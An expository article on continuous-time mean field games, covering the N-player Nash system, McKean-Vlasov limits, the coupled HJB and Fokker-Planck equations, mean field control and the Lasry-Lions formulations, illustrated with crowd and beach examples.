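# The founding continuous-time mean field games of Lasry and Lions and of Huang, Caines and Malhamé, and why they are hard to solve for general agent dynamics

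## Games with many players before mean field games

A mean field game models a very large population of small, similar agents. Each agent tries to keep its own costs low, and the others affect it only through the distribution of the whole population. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory in the mid-2000s, as did the control theorists Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, working independently. Typical applications include crowds, road traffic, wireless networks and markets with many small firms. Both groups started from the older stochastic differential game with N players, which is easy to write down for any N but very hard to solve once N exceeds three or four.

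### One agent

Take a pedestrian crossing a station concourse. Her state X is her position, a pair of coordinates. Her control α is the velocity she chooses, and jostling adds random movement on top. Over a short time dt her position changes by

dX = α dt + √(2ν) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Its increments over separate time intervals are independent, and the increment over an interval of length s is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s in each coordinate. The number ν sets the strength of the noise: a pedestrian who kept α = 0 would after time t have moved by a random amount with variance 2νt in each coordinate. An equation like this, with a drift term and a noise term, is called a stochastic differential equation, and it is controlled because the agent chooses α. The general form is dX = b(X, α, m)dt + √(2ν)dB, in which the drift b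 may depend on the state, the control and the distribution m of the other agents. For a firm, X could be its production capacity, α its rate of investment and the noise its breakdowns and windfalls.

The pedestrian wants to make her expected cost small,

J = E[ ∫₀ᵀ L(X, α) dt + G(X_T) ],

where E is the average over the noise, L is a running cost and G a terminal cost at the deadline T. L might be |α|²/2 for the effort of walking fast, and G might grow with her distance from the right platform when the train leaves.

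Noise keeps pushing her off any path she plans, so a timetable of velocities fixed in advance usually serves her badly. She does better with a feedback control, a rule α(t, x) that gives the velocity for every time and position. Cardaliaguet and Porretta, in *An introduction to Mean Field Game theory*, explain why such a rule is enough: if she knows the best cost she can reach from each position at some later time, she only has to optimise up to that time, and nothing about her past enters the calculation. The best cost still achievable from time t and position x is the value function u(t, x). It solves a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, which runs backward from the deadline. The equation contains the Hamiltonian

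H(x, p) = sup over α of [ −α·p − L(x, α) ],

and the best velocity is −D_pH(x, Du), where Du is the gradient of u in x and D_pH the derivative of H in p. With L = |α|²/2 this is easy to work out. The Hamiltonian is |p|²/2 and the best velocity is −Du, so the pedestrian walks straight down the slope of her value function.

### N agents

When N pedestrians share the concourse, each one's cost can depend on where the others are. Agent i has position Xᵢ, control αᵢ and an independent Brownian motion. She incurs a cost L(Xᵢ, αᵢ) + Fᵢ(X₁, …, X_N) per unit of time, where Fᵢ is her discomfort from the crowd around her. Her terminal cost Gᵢ may also depend on everyone's position. Her best control is therefore defined only once the others' controls are given.

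The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent can lower its own cost by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. That is, Jᵢ(α*) ≤ Jᵢ(αᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative strategy αᵢ, where α*₋ᵢ denotes the equilibrium strategies of all the other agents. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, an agent can lower its cost by at most ε by deviating, so the right-hand side becomes Jᵢ(αᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) + ε. This weaker notion suits approximate solutions, whether the error comes from numerical computation or from replacing a finite population with an infinite one.

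One also has to settle what the agents can observe. Hu, Long and Zhou (2025), in *Finite-Agent Stochastic Differential Games on Large Graphs*, point out that different information leads to different kinds of strategy, and they work with the Markovian kind, in which agent i's action is a function of time and of the current states of all N players. That is the direct extension of feedback control from one agent to many. Each agent then has a value function vᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N) that depends on the joint state. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, write the resulting equations, which they call the Nash system. Without noise common to all the players, it reads, for i = 1, …, N,

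−∂ₜvᵢ − ν Σⱼ Δⱼvᵢ + H(xᵢ, Dᵢvᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} D_pH(xⱼ, Dⱼvⱼ)·Dⱼvᵢ = Fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N),

with vᵢ = Gᵢ at time T. Dⱼ and Δⱼ are the gradient and the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives) in the position of agent j.

The second term is the effect of all the agents' noise on agent i's expected cost, and H(xᵢ, Dᵢvᵢ) comes from her own optimisation. The last sum on the left makes the system hard to solve. Agent j moves with velocity −D_pH(xⱼ, Dⱼvⱼ), which changes the joint state and therefore agent i's expected cost. Each agent's equation thus contains the unknown value functions of all the others, so the N equations have to be solved together.

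The size of these equations is a greater difficulty than their coupling. Fifty agents in the plane have 100 coordinates between them, so the system has 50 unknown functions, each of 100 variables plus time. The standard way to solve a partial differential equation is to store the unknown function on a grid. Ten points per axis is a coarse grid, with points more than five metres apart in a concourse 50 metres wide. Such a grid has 100 nodes for one pedestrian and 10¹⁰ for five. At eight bytes a number, storing one function for five pedestrians at one instant takes 80 gigabytes. Ten pedestrians need 10²⁰ nodes, which is more than any computer can store, and fifty need 10¹⁰⁰.

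Symmetry helps less than one might hope. Cardaliaguet and colleagues note that if the agents are interchangeable, one function serves all of them, and it depends only on an agent's own position and on how the others are distributed, regardless of which agent is where. On the coarse grid, this function has one value for each way to place 49 indistinguishable agents on 100 points, times 100 positions for the agent herself, or roughly 4.5 × 10⁴¹ values.

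Some games can be solved without a grid. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the value functions are also quadratic, and ordinary differential equations determine their coefficients. *Linearly Solvable Continuous-Time General-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) describes another special class, in which a change of variables separates the HJB equations and makes them linear, so that random simulation can solve them. For more general games, researchers now approximate the value functions or the strategies with neural networks. Hu and colleagues build on fictitious play, an old scheme in which each player repeatedly solves a one-player problem against the others' previous strategies. In *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games*, Adams, Cullen and Alpcan (2026) trained one network per player on a chase with three pursuers and one evader, far fewer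 players than the hundreds of people in a station concourse. Position and velocity in three dimensions for four players already give a joint state of 24 dimensions, too many for a grid. The guarantee for their result was loose, with a certified bound of ε ≈ 22 over a horizon of 10 time units, while the estimate from the training error was near 0.06.

The other difficulty is information, and a faster computer would not remove it. Agent i's equilibrium velocity is −D_pH(xᵢ, Dᵢvᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N)), so to follow it she has to know where every other agent is at every moment. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, observe that if the agents differ in their dynamics, each also needs the dynamic parameters of all the others. This was their reason for looking for simpler strategies. Real pedestrians use much less information. They look at how dense the crowd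 is and where it is heading, which suggests that most of the detail in the joint state is irrelevant to a good decision. Two older lines of work had made that intuition precise, each for half of the problem.

### Players too small to matter

The first approach came from economics. In the 1960s Robert Aumann modelled large markets with a continuum of traders, and David Schmeidler (1973) and later Andreu Mas-Colell defined and studied Nash equilibria for games of this type, also called nonatomic games. The set of players is an interval such as [0, 1] instead of a list 1, …, N. Each player is a point of length zero, so one player's actions don't change any aggregate. Voters in an election and drivers choosing between roads are close to this situation.

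Each player can then treat the population's behaviour as given, which simplifies the equilibrium condition. Suppose each player picks a point x from some set to minimise F(x, m), where m is the distribution of all players' choices. Then m is an equilibrium if every point that players choose minimises F(·, m). Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, derives this condition as the limit of N-player games.

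In one example, bathers choose where to sit on a long straight beach with a café at 0. A bather at x wants to minimize the sum of x²/2, for walking to the café, and log m(x), for crowding, where m(x) is the density of bathers at x. In equilibrium, this sum must equal the same constant λ at every occupied spot. Solving for m gives a multiple of e^(−x²/2), and since the total population is 1, m is the standard Gaussian density. The sum is then −½ log(2π), about −0.92, everywhere on the beach, so nobody gains by moving. The equilibrium can therefore be found by solving one equation for m instead of N interdependent best-response problems.

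For finite populations, Cardaliaguet proves that if F varies smoothly enough with the distribution (Lipschitz continuity suffices), then for any ε > 0 and all large enough N, it is an ε-Nash equilibrium for each of N players to draw a point independently at random from m. The theorem does not cover the beach example, which uses the density at x, because fifty bathers are separate points and have no density there. To apply it, one would have to replace the density with something like the number of people within five metres. This distinction between local and averaged crowding also changes the analysis of mean field games considerably.

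In these games, each player chooses once and the game ends. Huang and colleagues remarked in 2006 that research on games with large populations had mostly used such static models. A pedestrian, by contrast, chooses a velocity at every instant, and her past choices determine her current position.

### Interacting particles

Physics had the movement. Consider N particles that follow

dXᵢ = b(Xᵢ, m^N) dt + √(2ν) dBᵢ,

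where m^N is the empirical distribution, which puts mass 1/N on the position of each particle. The drift b is a fixed function, and each particle meets the others only through m^N.

For finite N the empirical distribution is random. If the particles were independent, the law of large numbers would make it settle down: the empirical distribution of N independent draws converges to the distribution they come from. Interacting particles are not independent, but the influence of any one on any other is of order 1/N, so for large N they should be nearly so. Mark Kac gave this idea its first rigorous form, according to *On the exponential ergodicity of the McKean-Vlasov SDE* (2023), in his work on the kinetic theory of gases. Physicists and mathematicians speak of "propagation of chaos", where chaos means independence. If the particles start out independent, then in the limit of large N any fixed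 handful of them remains so at later times. Henry McKean extended the idea to particles with Brownian noise in 1966. In the limit each particle follows what is now called the McKean-Vlasov equation,

dX = b(X, m(t)) dt + √(2ν) dB, where m(t) is the distribution of X(t) itself.

The coefficients of this equation depend on the law of its own solution. Huang and colleagues call a process and a flow of distributions a consistent pair when the process solves the equation with that flow inserted and has exactly that flow as its distribution. The distribution is no longer random, and its density solves a partial differential equation that runs forward from the initial distribution, a nonlinear Fokker-Planck equation:

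∂ₜm − νΔm + div(m b(x, m)) = 0.

The case b(x, m) = κ(m̄ − x), where m̄ is the mean of m, can be solved by hand. Each particle drifts toward the average position at rate κ. Averaging the N equations cancels the attractions, so the average position moves as the average of N independent Brownian motions, scaled by √(2ν). Its variance after time t is 2νt/N. With 100 particles, the average therefore typically moves a tenth as far as a free particle would. As N grows to infinity, the average stays where it started, so each particle is pulled toward a fixed known point and its motion can be computed without tracking the others. Its position settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance ν/κ.

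For a bounded, Lipschitz continuous drift, there is also a bound on the error. Cardaliaguet and colleagues recall that if each particle is coupled to a limiting particle with the same starting point and the same noise, the expected distance between the two is at most a constant times N^(−1/2) on the line, N^(−1/2) with an extra logarithmic factor in the plane, and N^(−1/3) in three-dimensional space. Halving the bound in three dimensions therefore takes eight times as many particles. The limiting problem is still much smaller, because its unknown is one density on the plane, which takes 100 nodes on the coarse grid from before, however large the crowd is.

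### Why particles are not enough

Pedestrians cannot simply be treated as particles, partly because the drift b has to be specified. For a gas, it comes from the laws of physics. For pedestrians in equilibrium, it is −D_pH(xᵢ, Dᵢvᵢ), where vᵢ comes from the Nash system, which nobody can solve. Cardaliaguet and colleagues stress that this drift also changes with N in a way that is hard to estimate, so the standard theorems on propagation of chaos do not apply to it.

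The other problem is that particles have no foresight and respond only to the current distribution. But a pedestrian who knows that a full train arrives in two minutes moves away from that platform now, while it is still empty. In *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines derive the equation of motion for optimising agents with linear individual dynamics and quadratic costs. Its drift at time t contains an integral over the distributions at all later times, with weights that decay exponentially into the future. An ordinary McKean-Vlasov equation can be solved forward in time from its initial distribution, but this one cannot, because even the first step depends on the population's future distributions. Huang, Malhamé and Caines also remark that statistical physics and the theory of dynamic games had until then developed with little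 contact.

Some economists had meanwhile built models with all the ingredients of a mean field game. In the heterogeneous-agent models of the 1990s, associated above all with Rao Aiyagari and with Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, many households each face random income and save against bad years. Each household is too small to affect the interest rate and takes it as given, but their combined savings determine it. In a solution, the households' saving plans are optimal at the interest rates they expect, and the resulting distribution of wealth produces those rates. Krusell and Smith also added shocks that hit the whole economy at once, which correspond to common noise in a mean field game. These models were often in discrete time and addressed particular questions about saving and wealth. Cardaliaguet and colleagues describe the equations of mean field games as continuous-time analogues of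 these models.

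## Mean field equilibrium and its two equations

A mean field equilibrium has the same two-part structure as a solution of the heterogeneous-agent models, with the population distribution in place of the interest rate. This distribution changes over time, so the agents take as given a measure flow, the family of distributions m(t) for t from 0 to T.

### The two requirements

Consider one typical agent, the representative agent, who is too small to change the population distribution. Her starting position is a random draw from the initial distribution m₀. If she expects the flow m and uses the feedback control α, her expected cost is

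J(α; m) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ L(X, α, m(t)) dt + G(X_T, m(T)) ], where dX = b(X, α, m(t)) dt + √(2ν) dB.

A mean field equilibrium is a control α* together with a flow m that satisfies two conditions, which Achdou and Laurière state in *Mean Field Games and Applications* (2020):

1. Optimality: J(α*; m) ≤ J(α; m) for every control α.
2. Consistency: at every time t, m(t) is the distribution of X(t) when the agent uses α*.

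In the station, optimality means that a pedestrian who knows how dense the crowd will be at each place and minute cannot do better by walking differently. Consistency means that this crowd actually forms when everyone walks that way. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If all pedestrians stand still and only jostling spreads them out, the resulting flow is consistent with their behaviour, but that behaviour is not optimal because most of them miss their trains. If they all respond optimally to a forecast of an empty concourse, they crowd onto the same staircase, so the forecast is wrong and consistency fails.

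### Why an agent may take the flow as given

In the optimality condition, m stays fixed while α varies. This is only approximately true for a finite crowd. If one pedestrian in a concourse of 500 people ends up ten metres from where she would otherwise have been, the average position shifts by two centimetres. If the drift b depends on the distribution, her detour also changes the other 499 paths, but each changes by order 1/500, so the average of these changes is also of order 1/500. Both effects vanish as N grows.

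Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012), in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, make this argument for strategies in which each agent's action depends only on the time and the agent's own state. In a Nash equilibrium, the other agents' strategies are held fixed when one agent deviates, so in a large population the distribution of their states also stays nearly fixed, by the law of large numbers. Huang and colleagues likewise treat the flow as an exogenous signal while the agent optimises. The population still affects the agent, because the 499 others together determine how crowded her route is.

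### The agent's equation

With m frozen, the representative agent has an ordinary control problem, in which the costs and the drift vary over time because m(t) does. Her value function is

u(t, x) = inf over α of E[ ∫ₜᵀ L(X, α, m(s)) ds + G(X_T, m(T)) ], with X(t) = x.

Over a short time h she pays about L·h, and from then on she can do no better than the value function at her new position. Dynamic programming therefore gives

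u(t, x) ≈ inf over α of E[ L(x, α, m(t)) h + u(t+h, X(t+h)) ].

To evaluate the last term one needs Itô's formula, which is a Taylor expansion with one more term than usual. In time h the drift moves the agent by b·h, while the noise moves her by a random amount of size about √h. The square of √h is h, so the second-order effect of the noise is as large as the first-order effect of the drift. The noise has mean zero, so its own first-order effect averages out. Its variance of 2νh in each coordinate, times half the second derivative of u, leaves νΔu·h. Together,

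E[ u(t+h, X(t+h)) ] ≈ u(t, x) + h (∂ₜu + b·Du + νΔu).

Inserting this, cancelling u(t, x), dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives

0 = ∂ₜu + νΔu + inf over α of [ L(x, α, m(t)) + b(x, α, m(t))·Du ].

The Hamiltonian is H(x, p, m) = sup over α of [ −b·p − L ], so the infimum equals −H(x, Du, m(t)). After a change of sign, this is the HJB equation

−∂ₜu − νΔu + H(x, Du, m(t)) = 0, with u(T, x) = G(x, m(T)).

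The equation for u is easier to interpret when written as −∂ₜu = νΔu − H. The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost at a fixed position falls as the deadline approaches. The term νΔu is the effect of noise. At the bottom of a valley in u, every random push leads uphill, so noise raises the expected cost. At the top of a ridge, noise lowers it. The term −H is the smallest achievable sum of the current cost and the change in later costs due to movement. For a pedestrian with effort cost |α|²/2, walking down the slope of u at speed |Du| reduces the remaining cost at the rate |Du|². The effort adds cost at half that rate, so the net reduction is |Du|²/2.

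The Hamiltonian also determines the optimal drift. For each fixed α, −b·p − L is a linear function of p with slope −b, and H is the maximum of these functions at each p. If a single control α* attains the maximum at p = Du, H has the same slope there as the function for α*. This result, the envelope theorem, gives D_pH(x, Du, m) = −b(x, α*, m), so the optimal drift is −D_pH(x, Du, m(t)).

Cardaliaguet and Porretta confirm this by applying Itô's formula along the path of an agent who uses α*. Her expected cost is exactly u(t, x). With any other control, L + b·Du is at least −H at every moment, so her expected cost cannot be lower. The calculation requires a smooth u and a unique α*. Cardaliaguet and Porretta note that u is smooth when the noise acts in every direction and the Hamiltonian is smooth, but general dynamics need not have these properties.

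### The population's equation

If every agent uses this control, and their starting positions and noises are independent, then the agents are independent copies of one process, because the flow m in their drift and costs is still frozen. By the law of large numbers, the share of the population in any region approaches the probability that a single agent is there as the number of agents grows. We write m̃(t) for the resulting distribution, to distinguish it from the flow m that the agents expected.

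To find out how m̃ changes, take a smooth function φ that equals 1 on platform 3 and falls to zero just around it. Then ∫ φ m̃ dx is roughly the share of people on the platform. Itô's formula gives its rate of change,

d/dt ∫ φ m̃ dx = ∫ ( νΔφ − D_pH(x, Du, m)·Dφ ) m̃ dx.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ to m̃. The result holds for every such φ, so m̃ satisfies

∂ₜm̃ − νΔm̃ − div( m̃ D_pH(x, Du, m) ) = 0, with m̃(0) = m₀.

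This is a Fokker-Planck equation with the drift −D_pH. The diffusion term νΔm̃ levels out the density, because random movement carries more people out of a dense spot than into it. The vector −m̃ D_pH is the flow of people due to their chosen movement, and its divergence is the net rate at which this flow carries people out of a spot. Both terms only move people around, so the total stays at 1.

At equilibrium the agents' anticipation is correct, so m̃ = m. The two equations together form the mean field game system:

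−∂ₜu − νΔu + H(x, Du, m) = 0, with u(T, x) = G(x, m(T)),

∂ₜm − νΔm − div( m D_pH(x, Du, m) ) = 0, with m(0) = m₀.

The system's unknowns are two functions of time and a single position, so representing them on the coarse grid of the previous section takes 200 numbers at each instant. The system depends on the noises being independent across agents. If a shock such as a cancelled train hits everyone at once, averaging over the population does not remove it, and m itself becomes random.

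### How the crowd enters the cost

In the general system, the population can affect both how costly a place is and how an agent moves through it. Many results concern the simpler case in which these effects separate. If the drift does not depend on m and the running cost is a sum L(x, α) + F(x, m), then the Hamiltonian splits into H(x, p) − F(x, m), and the HJB equation becomes

−∂ₜu − νΔu + H(x, Du) = F(x, m).

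This is a separable Hamiltonian. The crowd raises the running cost in some places, but for a given slope of u, an agent walks at the same speed in a dense crowd as in an empty hall. Congestion models are not separable. If the running cost of walking at velocity α through density m is (1 + m)|α|²/2, the Hamiltonian is |p|²/(2(1 + m)) and the optimal velocity is −Du/(1 + m). At density 3, a pedestrian walks a quarter as fast as in an empty hall with the same slope of u.

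Couplings also differ in which features of m an agent responds to. A local coupling F depends on the density m(x) at the agent's own position, while a nonlocal one depends on averages over the distribution, such as the mean position or a weighted count of nearby agents, ∫ k(x − y) m(y) dy. According to Cardaliaguet and Porretta, local couplings are common in models of crowd motion, while most economic applications use moments or other integrals. When k is smooth, the weighted count is a smooth function of x even if m consists of separate points and has no density. Achdou and Laurière point out that existence proofs are most elementary for smoothing couplings with separable Hamiltonians.

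For a game with a local coupling that has an exact solution, return to the bathers on the long beach with a café at 0, and let them move all afternoon. Each bather controls her velocity, with noise of strength ν = 1, and pays

α²/2 + x²/2 + (3/2) log m(t, x)

per unit of time for effort, distance from the café and crowding. The two equations are

−∂ₜu − ∂ₓₓu + (∂ₓu)²/2 = x²/2 + (3/2) log m,

∂ₜm − ∂ₓₓm − ∂ₓ(m ∂ₓu) = 0.

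If the bathers start from a Gaussian distribution around the café with variance 2, and the terminal cost is x²/4, then the distribution does not change over time and u(t, x) = x²/4 − c(T − t), with c about 1.40. This can be checked by substituting log m = −x²/4 − ½ log(4π) into the HJB equation. The right side becomes x²/8 plus a constant, which matches the x²/8 from (∂ₓu)²/2 on the left. The optimal velocity is −x/2, a drift back to the café that balances the spreading due to noise.

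Without the crowding cost, the steady solution has velocity −x and variance 1. Dislike of crowds therefore halves the speed at which bathers return to the café and doubles the variance of their positions.

### Conditions at both ends of the time interval

On this beach the distribution does not change over time. When a distribution does change, the two equations are much harder to solve together than separately, because u is known only at time T, m is known only at time 0, and neither calculation can start without results from the other. Stepping u backward from T requires m(T), which determines the terminal cost, and then m(t) at every earlier time. Stepping m forward from 0 requires the slope of u at time 0, which depends on all the costs still to come.

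Guessing u at time 0 and stepping both equations forward is unstable, because the HJB equation contains diffusion that runs backward in time. A forward calculation therefore amplifies small errors instead of smoothing them. With ν = 1, a ripple of wavelength 1 in u grows exponentially at a rate of 4π², or about 39, per unit of time, and shorter ripples grow faster.

Cardaliaguet gives an example in which this structure survives even after the problem has shrunk to a single ordinary differential equation. Many investors have to sell their holdings by a deadline T, and their combined sales push down the price. The average holding E(t) solves

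2κE″ + θE′ − 2φE = 0, with E(0) = E₀ and κE′(T) + A·E(T) = 0.

Here κ measures the cost of trading fast, and θ measures the effect of all the trading on the price. The penalties for shares still held before the deadline and at the deadline are φ and A, respectively. The starting holding is known, but the initial speed of selling depends on the condition at T. Cardaliaguet remarks that the standard theory for ordinary differential equations does not directly apply.

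That theory guarantees a solution when all conditions are set at the same time, but conditions set at two different times may contradict each other. For example, suppose x′ = y and y′ = −x, with x(0) = 1 and y(T) = 0. For T below π/2, the solution has y(0) = tan T. As T approaches π/2, y(0) grows without bound, and at T = π/2 no solution exists. If y(0) were fixed instead of y(T), a solution would exist for every T, whatever the value of y(0).

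The equilibrium problem can also be written as a fixed-point problem. For an assumed flow m, solving the HJB equation gives the optimal control, and solving the Fokker-Planck equation then gives the flow that this control produces. If the resulting flow equals m, then m is an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues call the step from flow to control the best-response map. The iteration can also start with a control. *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (2025) proves the two versions equivalent in its setting, but favors the one that starts with a flow because an agent may have several optimal controls for the same flow.

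Suppose all the bathers on the beach wrongly expect the crowd to have variance 3 throughout a long afternoon. Places near the café seem less crowded than they are at equilibrium, and for most of the afternoon the best velocity is about −0.71x. When everyone moves that way, the variance settles near 1.41. If the bathers then expect 1.41, the crowding cost near the café outweighs the advantage of being close to it, and they have reason to move outward. Only an expected variance of 2 produces a crowd with that same variance, and simply repeating the loop from 3 does not lead there. Practical algorithms therefore often move the expected flow only part of the way toward the resulting flow at each round.

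### One planner instead of many agents

A city that could tell every bather how to move would have a different problem. It would choose one feedback control for the whole population to minimise the average cost. Whenever the planner changes this control, the flow changes too. Write m^α for the flow that results when everyone uses α. At an equilibrium,

J(α*; m^α*) ≤ J(α; m^α*) for every α,

while the planner's optimal control satisfies

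J(α*; m^α*) ≤ J(α; m^α) for every α.

The planner's problem is called mean field control, or control of McKean-Vlasov dynamics. Carmona and colleagues explain that it differs from the game in the order of the steps. In the game, the agent optimises against a fixed flow, which is then matched to the result, whereas the planner ties the flow to the control before optimising. Carmona and colleagues also note that the planner's control is nearly optimal for a large finite population only if every change of control applies to all agents at once.

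*Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) points out that the two problems generally have different solutions even with identical costs and dynamics. In a separable game with a local coupling, the difference appears in the HJB equation. A bather at x incurs the cost F(x, m), and her presence raises the total cost to everyone else there by m ∂F/∂m. Only the planner counts this second amount, so the planner's equations contain F + m ∂F/∂m where the game has F. With the crowding cost (3/2) log m, the extra term is the constant 3/2, which does not change the slope of u. The planner would therefore have the bathers move exactly as they do at equilibrium in this case.

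This agreement is special to the logarithm. Suppose instead that each bather chooses a spot on the beach only once, with cost x²/2 + m(x). At equilibrium, the bathers occupy the beach up to a distance of 1.14 on either side of the café, and each has a cost of 0.655. The planner spreads them out to 1.44, which reduces the average cost to 0.624. The cost is now 0.52 next to the café and 1.04 at the edge, so bathers at the edge would gain by moving closer to the café if the planner let them.

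An equilibrium cannot have a lower average cost than the planner's solution, because the planner could choose the equilibrium control. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) measures the loss by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the planner's cost. In the beach example, this ratio is about 1.05.

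## The Lasry-Lions formulation

Lasry and Lions introduced mean field games in two short notes in the *Comptes Rendus* of the French Academy of Sciences in 2006 and in a longer article in 2007. They started from Nash equilibria of games with N players, let N go to infinity, and studied the partial differential equations that hold in the limit. The first note covers games with no end time, and the second covers games that end at a fixed time.

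### Players without a deadline

Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, assume that each player tries to minimise their average cost per unit of time over a very long period. This suits commuters who cross the same station for years better than a traveller who crosses it once. Lions (2007), in *Équations aux dérivées partielles et applications*, a summary of his autumn 2006 course in Paris, gives the details. The players move in the unit cube Q = [0, 1]^d with opposite faces glued together, so a player who leaves on the right comes back on the left. The space therefore has no walls, and players cannot drift off to infinity.

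Player i pays L(x, α) for moving and Fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N) for where everyone is. At a Nash equilibrium, for i = 1, …, N,

−νΔuᵢ + H(x, Duᵢ) + λᵢ = ∫ Fᵢ(x₁, …, x, …, x_N) ∏_{j≠i} mⱼ(xⱼ) dxⱼ,

−νΔmᵢ − div( mᵢ D_pH(x, Duᵢ) ) = 0.

On the right-hand side of the first equation, x is the i-th argument and the integral averages over the other players' positions. The density mᵢ gives the share of time that player i spends at each position.

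The constant λᵢ is player i's average cost per unit of time. It arises from the HJB equation with a deadline T when T is far away. Most of the remaining cost is then the average cost multiplied by the remaining time, so the value function is close to λ(T − t) + u(x). Its time derivative is −λ, which turns the HJB equation into the stationary one above. The term u(x) measures how much worse it is to start at x than elsewhere. The starting point matters less as time passes, because noise soon carries the player everywhere. Adding a constant to u leaves the equations unchanged, so Lions requires ∫u dx = 0 to fix this constant.

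The earlier example of bathers who move all afternoon has such a solution, but on an infinite beach instead of a periodic one. Their value function was x²/4 − c(T − t) with c ≈ 1.40, so λ ≈ −1.40. This matches the sum of the average costs over the crowd, which are 0.25 for effort, 1 for distance from the café and −2.65 for crowding. The crowding cost is negative because log m is negative at densities below 1.

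### Letting N grow

Each uᵢ depends only on player i's position because the players here observe only their own positions. In the Nash system of the first section, the value functions depended on everyone's positions. Since each player now reacts only to her own position and the noises are independent, the players' positions are also independent in the long run. For fifty pedestrians on the coarse grid of 100 nodes, about 10,000 numbers describe the unknown functions, while the Nash system needed a grid of 10¹⁰⁰ nodes.

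The limit depends on this assumption about information. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2019), in *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games*, study symmetric games with long-run average costs whose players can base their actions on the past positions of all players. Their example has a single mean field equilibrium, yet as N grows the Nash equilibria have a large set of limiting payoffs. So the first note's limit theorem, which covers players who observe only themselves, does not extend to all Nash equilibria of the same game.

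For the limit, Lions also assumes symmetry. All players have the same cost function F, and the others enter it only through their empirical distribution:

Fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N) = F(xᵢ, m^{N−1}), where m^{N−1} puts mass 1/(N − 1) on each of the other players.

F must be Lipschitz in x, with bounds that hold for every distribution, and a small change in the distribution may change it only slightly. The theorem then applies to any sequence of Nash equilibria, including ones in which the players behave differently from each other. Two players i and j face crowds that differ in one person out of N − 1, so their costs are nearly equal, and the differences between their λ, u and m vanish as N grows. Since the positions are independent, the law of large numbers makes the empirical distribution nearly deterministic, so the integral on the right approaches F(x, m). Along a subsequence, the N pairs of equations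 converge to a single pair, the stationary mean field game system:

−νΔu + H(x, Du) + λ = F(x, m),

−νΔm − div( m D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0, with ∫ m dx = 1.

The theorem is stated for subsequences because different subsequences might converge to different equilibria. Lions showed that this cannot happen when F satisfies a monotonicity condition, roughly that players dislike crowds. Without such a condition, there can be several equilibria, as there generally are for finite N.

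The theorem again does not cover the bathers' cost log m(x), which is a local coupling. Lions handles this by first replacing m with its average over a small neighbourhood, then shrinking the neighbourhood. He warns that proving existence then requires a separate, detailed study with many different cases.

For the quadratic effort cost |α|²/2, the stationary system reduces to a single equation. The second equation gives m proportional to e^(−u/ν). If φ denotes the square root of m, substituting u = −2ν log φ (plus a constant) into the first equation leaves

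−2ν²Δφ + F(x, φ²) φ = λφ.

This form also appears in quantum mechanics, where φ is a wave function, F is the potential energy that the particles create for each other, and λ is an energy level. Lions lists equations of this kind, called Hartree equations, among the classical models that are special cases of the theory. He also mentions ordinary interacting particles, which correspond to players with no choices to make.

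### One functional for the whole population

In *Jeux à champ moyen. II*, Lasry and Lions (2006) study the game with a deadline and prove general existence and uniqueness results for the backward-forward system of the previous section. Cardaliaguet and Porretta give a version for a periodic domain and a separable Hamiltonian. A solution exists for every initial distribution if F and G map distributions to functions of x with bounded slopes, H is convex in p, and H satisfies either the growth condition |D_pH| ≤ c(1 + |p|) or the growth condition D_xH·p ≥ −c(1 + |p|²). Either growth condition bounds the slope of u for any flow the agents expect, which limits how fast they move. Uniqueness again follows from monotonicity.

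Lasry and Lions also found that the system can express the optimality conditions of one control problem, in which the density m is the state. Suppose that the velocity is α, that the coupling F(x, m(x)) is local, and that the terminal cost G(x, m(x)) is local too. Define

Φ(x, m) = ∫₀^m F(x, s) ds and Γ(x, m) = ∫₀^m G(x, s) ds,

and choose m and α to minimise

𝒥(m, α) = ∫₀ᵀ ∫ [ m L(x, α) + Φ(x, m) ] dx dt + ∫ Γ(x, m(T)) dx,

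subject to ∂ₜm − νΔm + div(mα) = 0 and m(0) = m₀.

The constraint is the Fokker-Planck equation for agents who move with velocity α. To handle it, multiply it by a function u(t, x), the Lagrange multiplier, integrate, and subtract the result from 𝒥. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from m to u, which gives

∫₀ᵀ ∫ [ m ( L + ∂ₜu + νΔu + α·Du ) + Φ(x, m) ] dx dt + ∫ [ Γ(x, m(T)) − u(T) m(T) ] dx + ∫ u(0) m₀ dx.

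At an optimum, small changes in α, m and m(T) must have no first-order effect on this expression.

- Changing α: wherever there are agents, α must minimise L + α·Du. The minimum is −H(x, Du), and the minimiser is α = −D_pH(x, Du).
- Changing m at times before T: L + ∂ₜu + νΔu + α·Du + F(x, m) = 0, because F is the derivative of Φ. Inserting the optimal α gives −∂ₜu − νΔu + H(x, Du) = F(x, m), the HJB equation.
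- Changing m(T): u(T, x) = G(x, m(T)), the terminal condition.

Substituting the optimal α into the constraint gives the second equation of the mean field game system. The constraint's multiplier u is the value function of a single agent.

The reason is easiest to see in a static version of the game. If a few people switch from x to y, the integral of Φ changes by F(y, m) − F(x, m) for each of them, which is also the change in that person's crowding cost. So nobody gains by switching when the functional is at a minimum. Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game.

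The potential 𝒥 differs from the population's total cost. In the game where each bather chooses a spot once, at cost x²/2 + m(x), the total cost is the integral of (x²/2)m + m². The potential is the integral of (x²/2)m + m²/2, which counts crowding at half its actual cost. The equilibrium has a lower potential than the planner's distribution (0.393 against 0.416) but a higher average cost.

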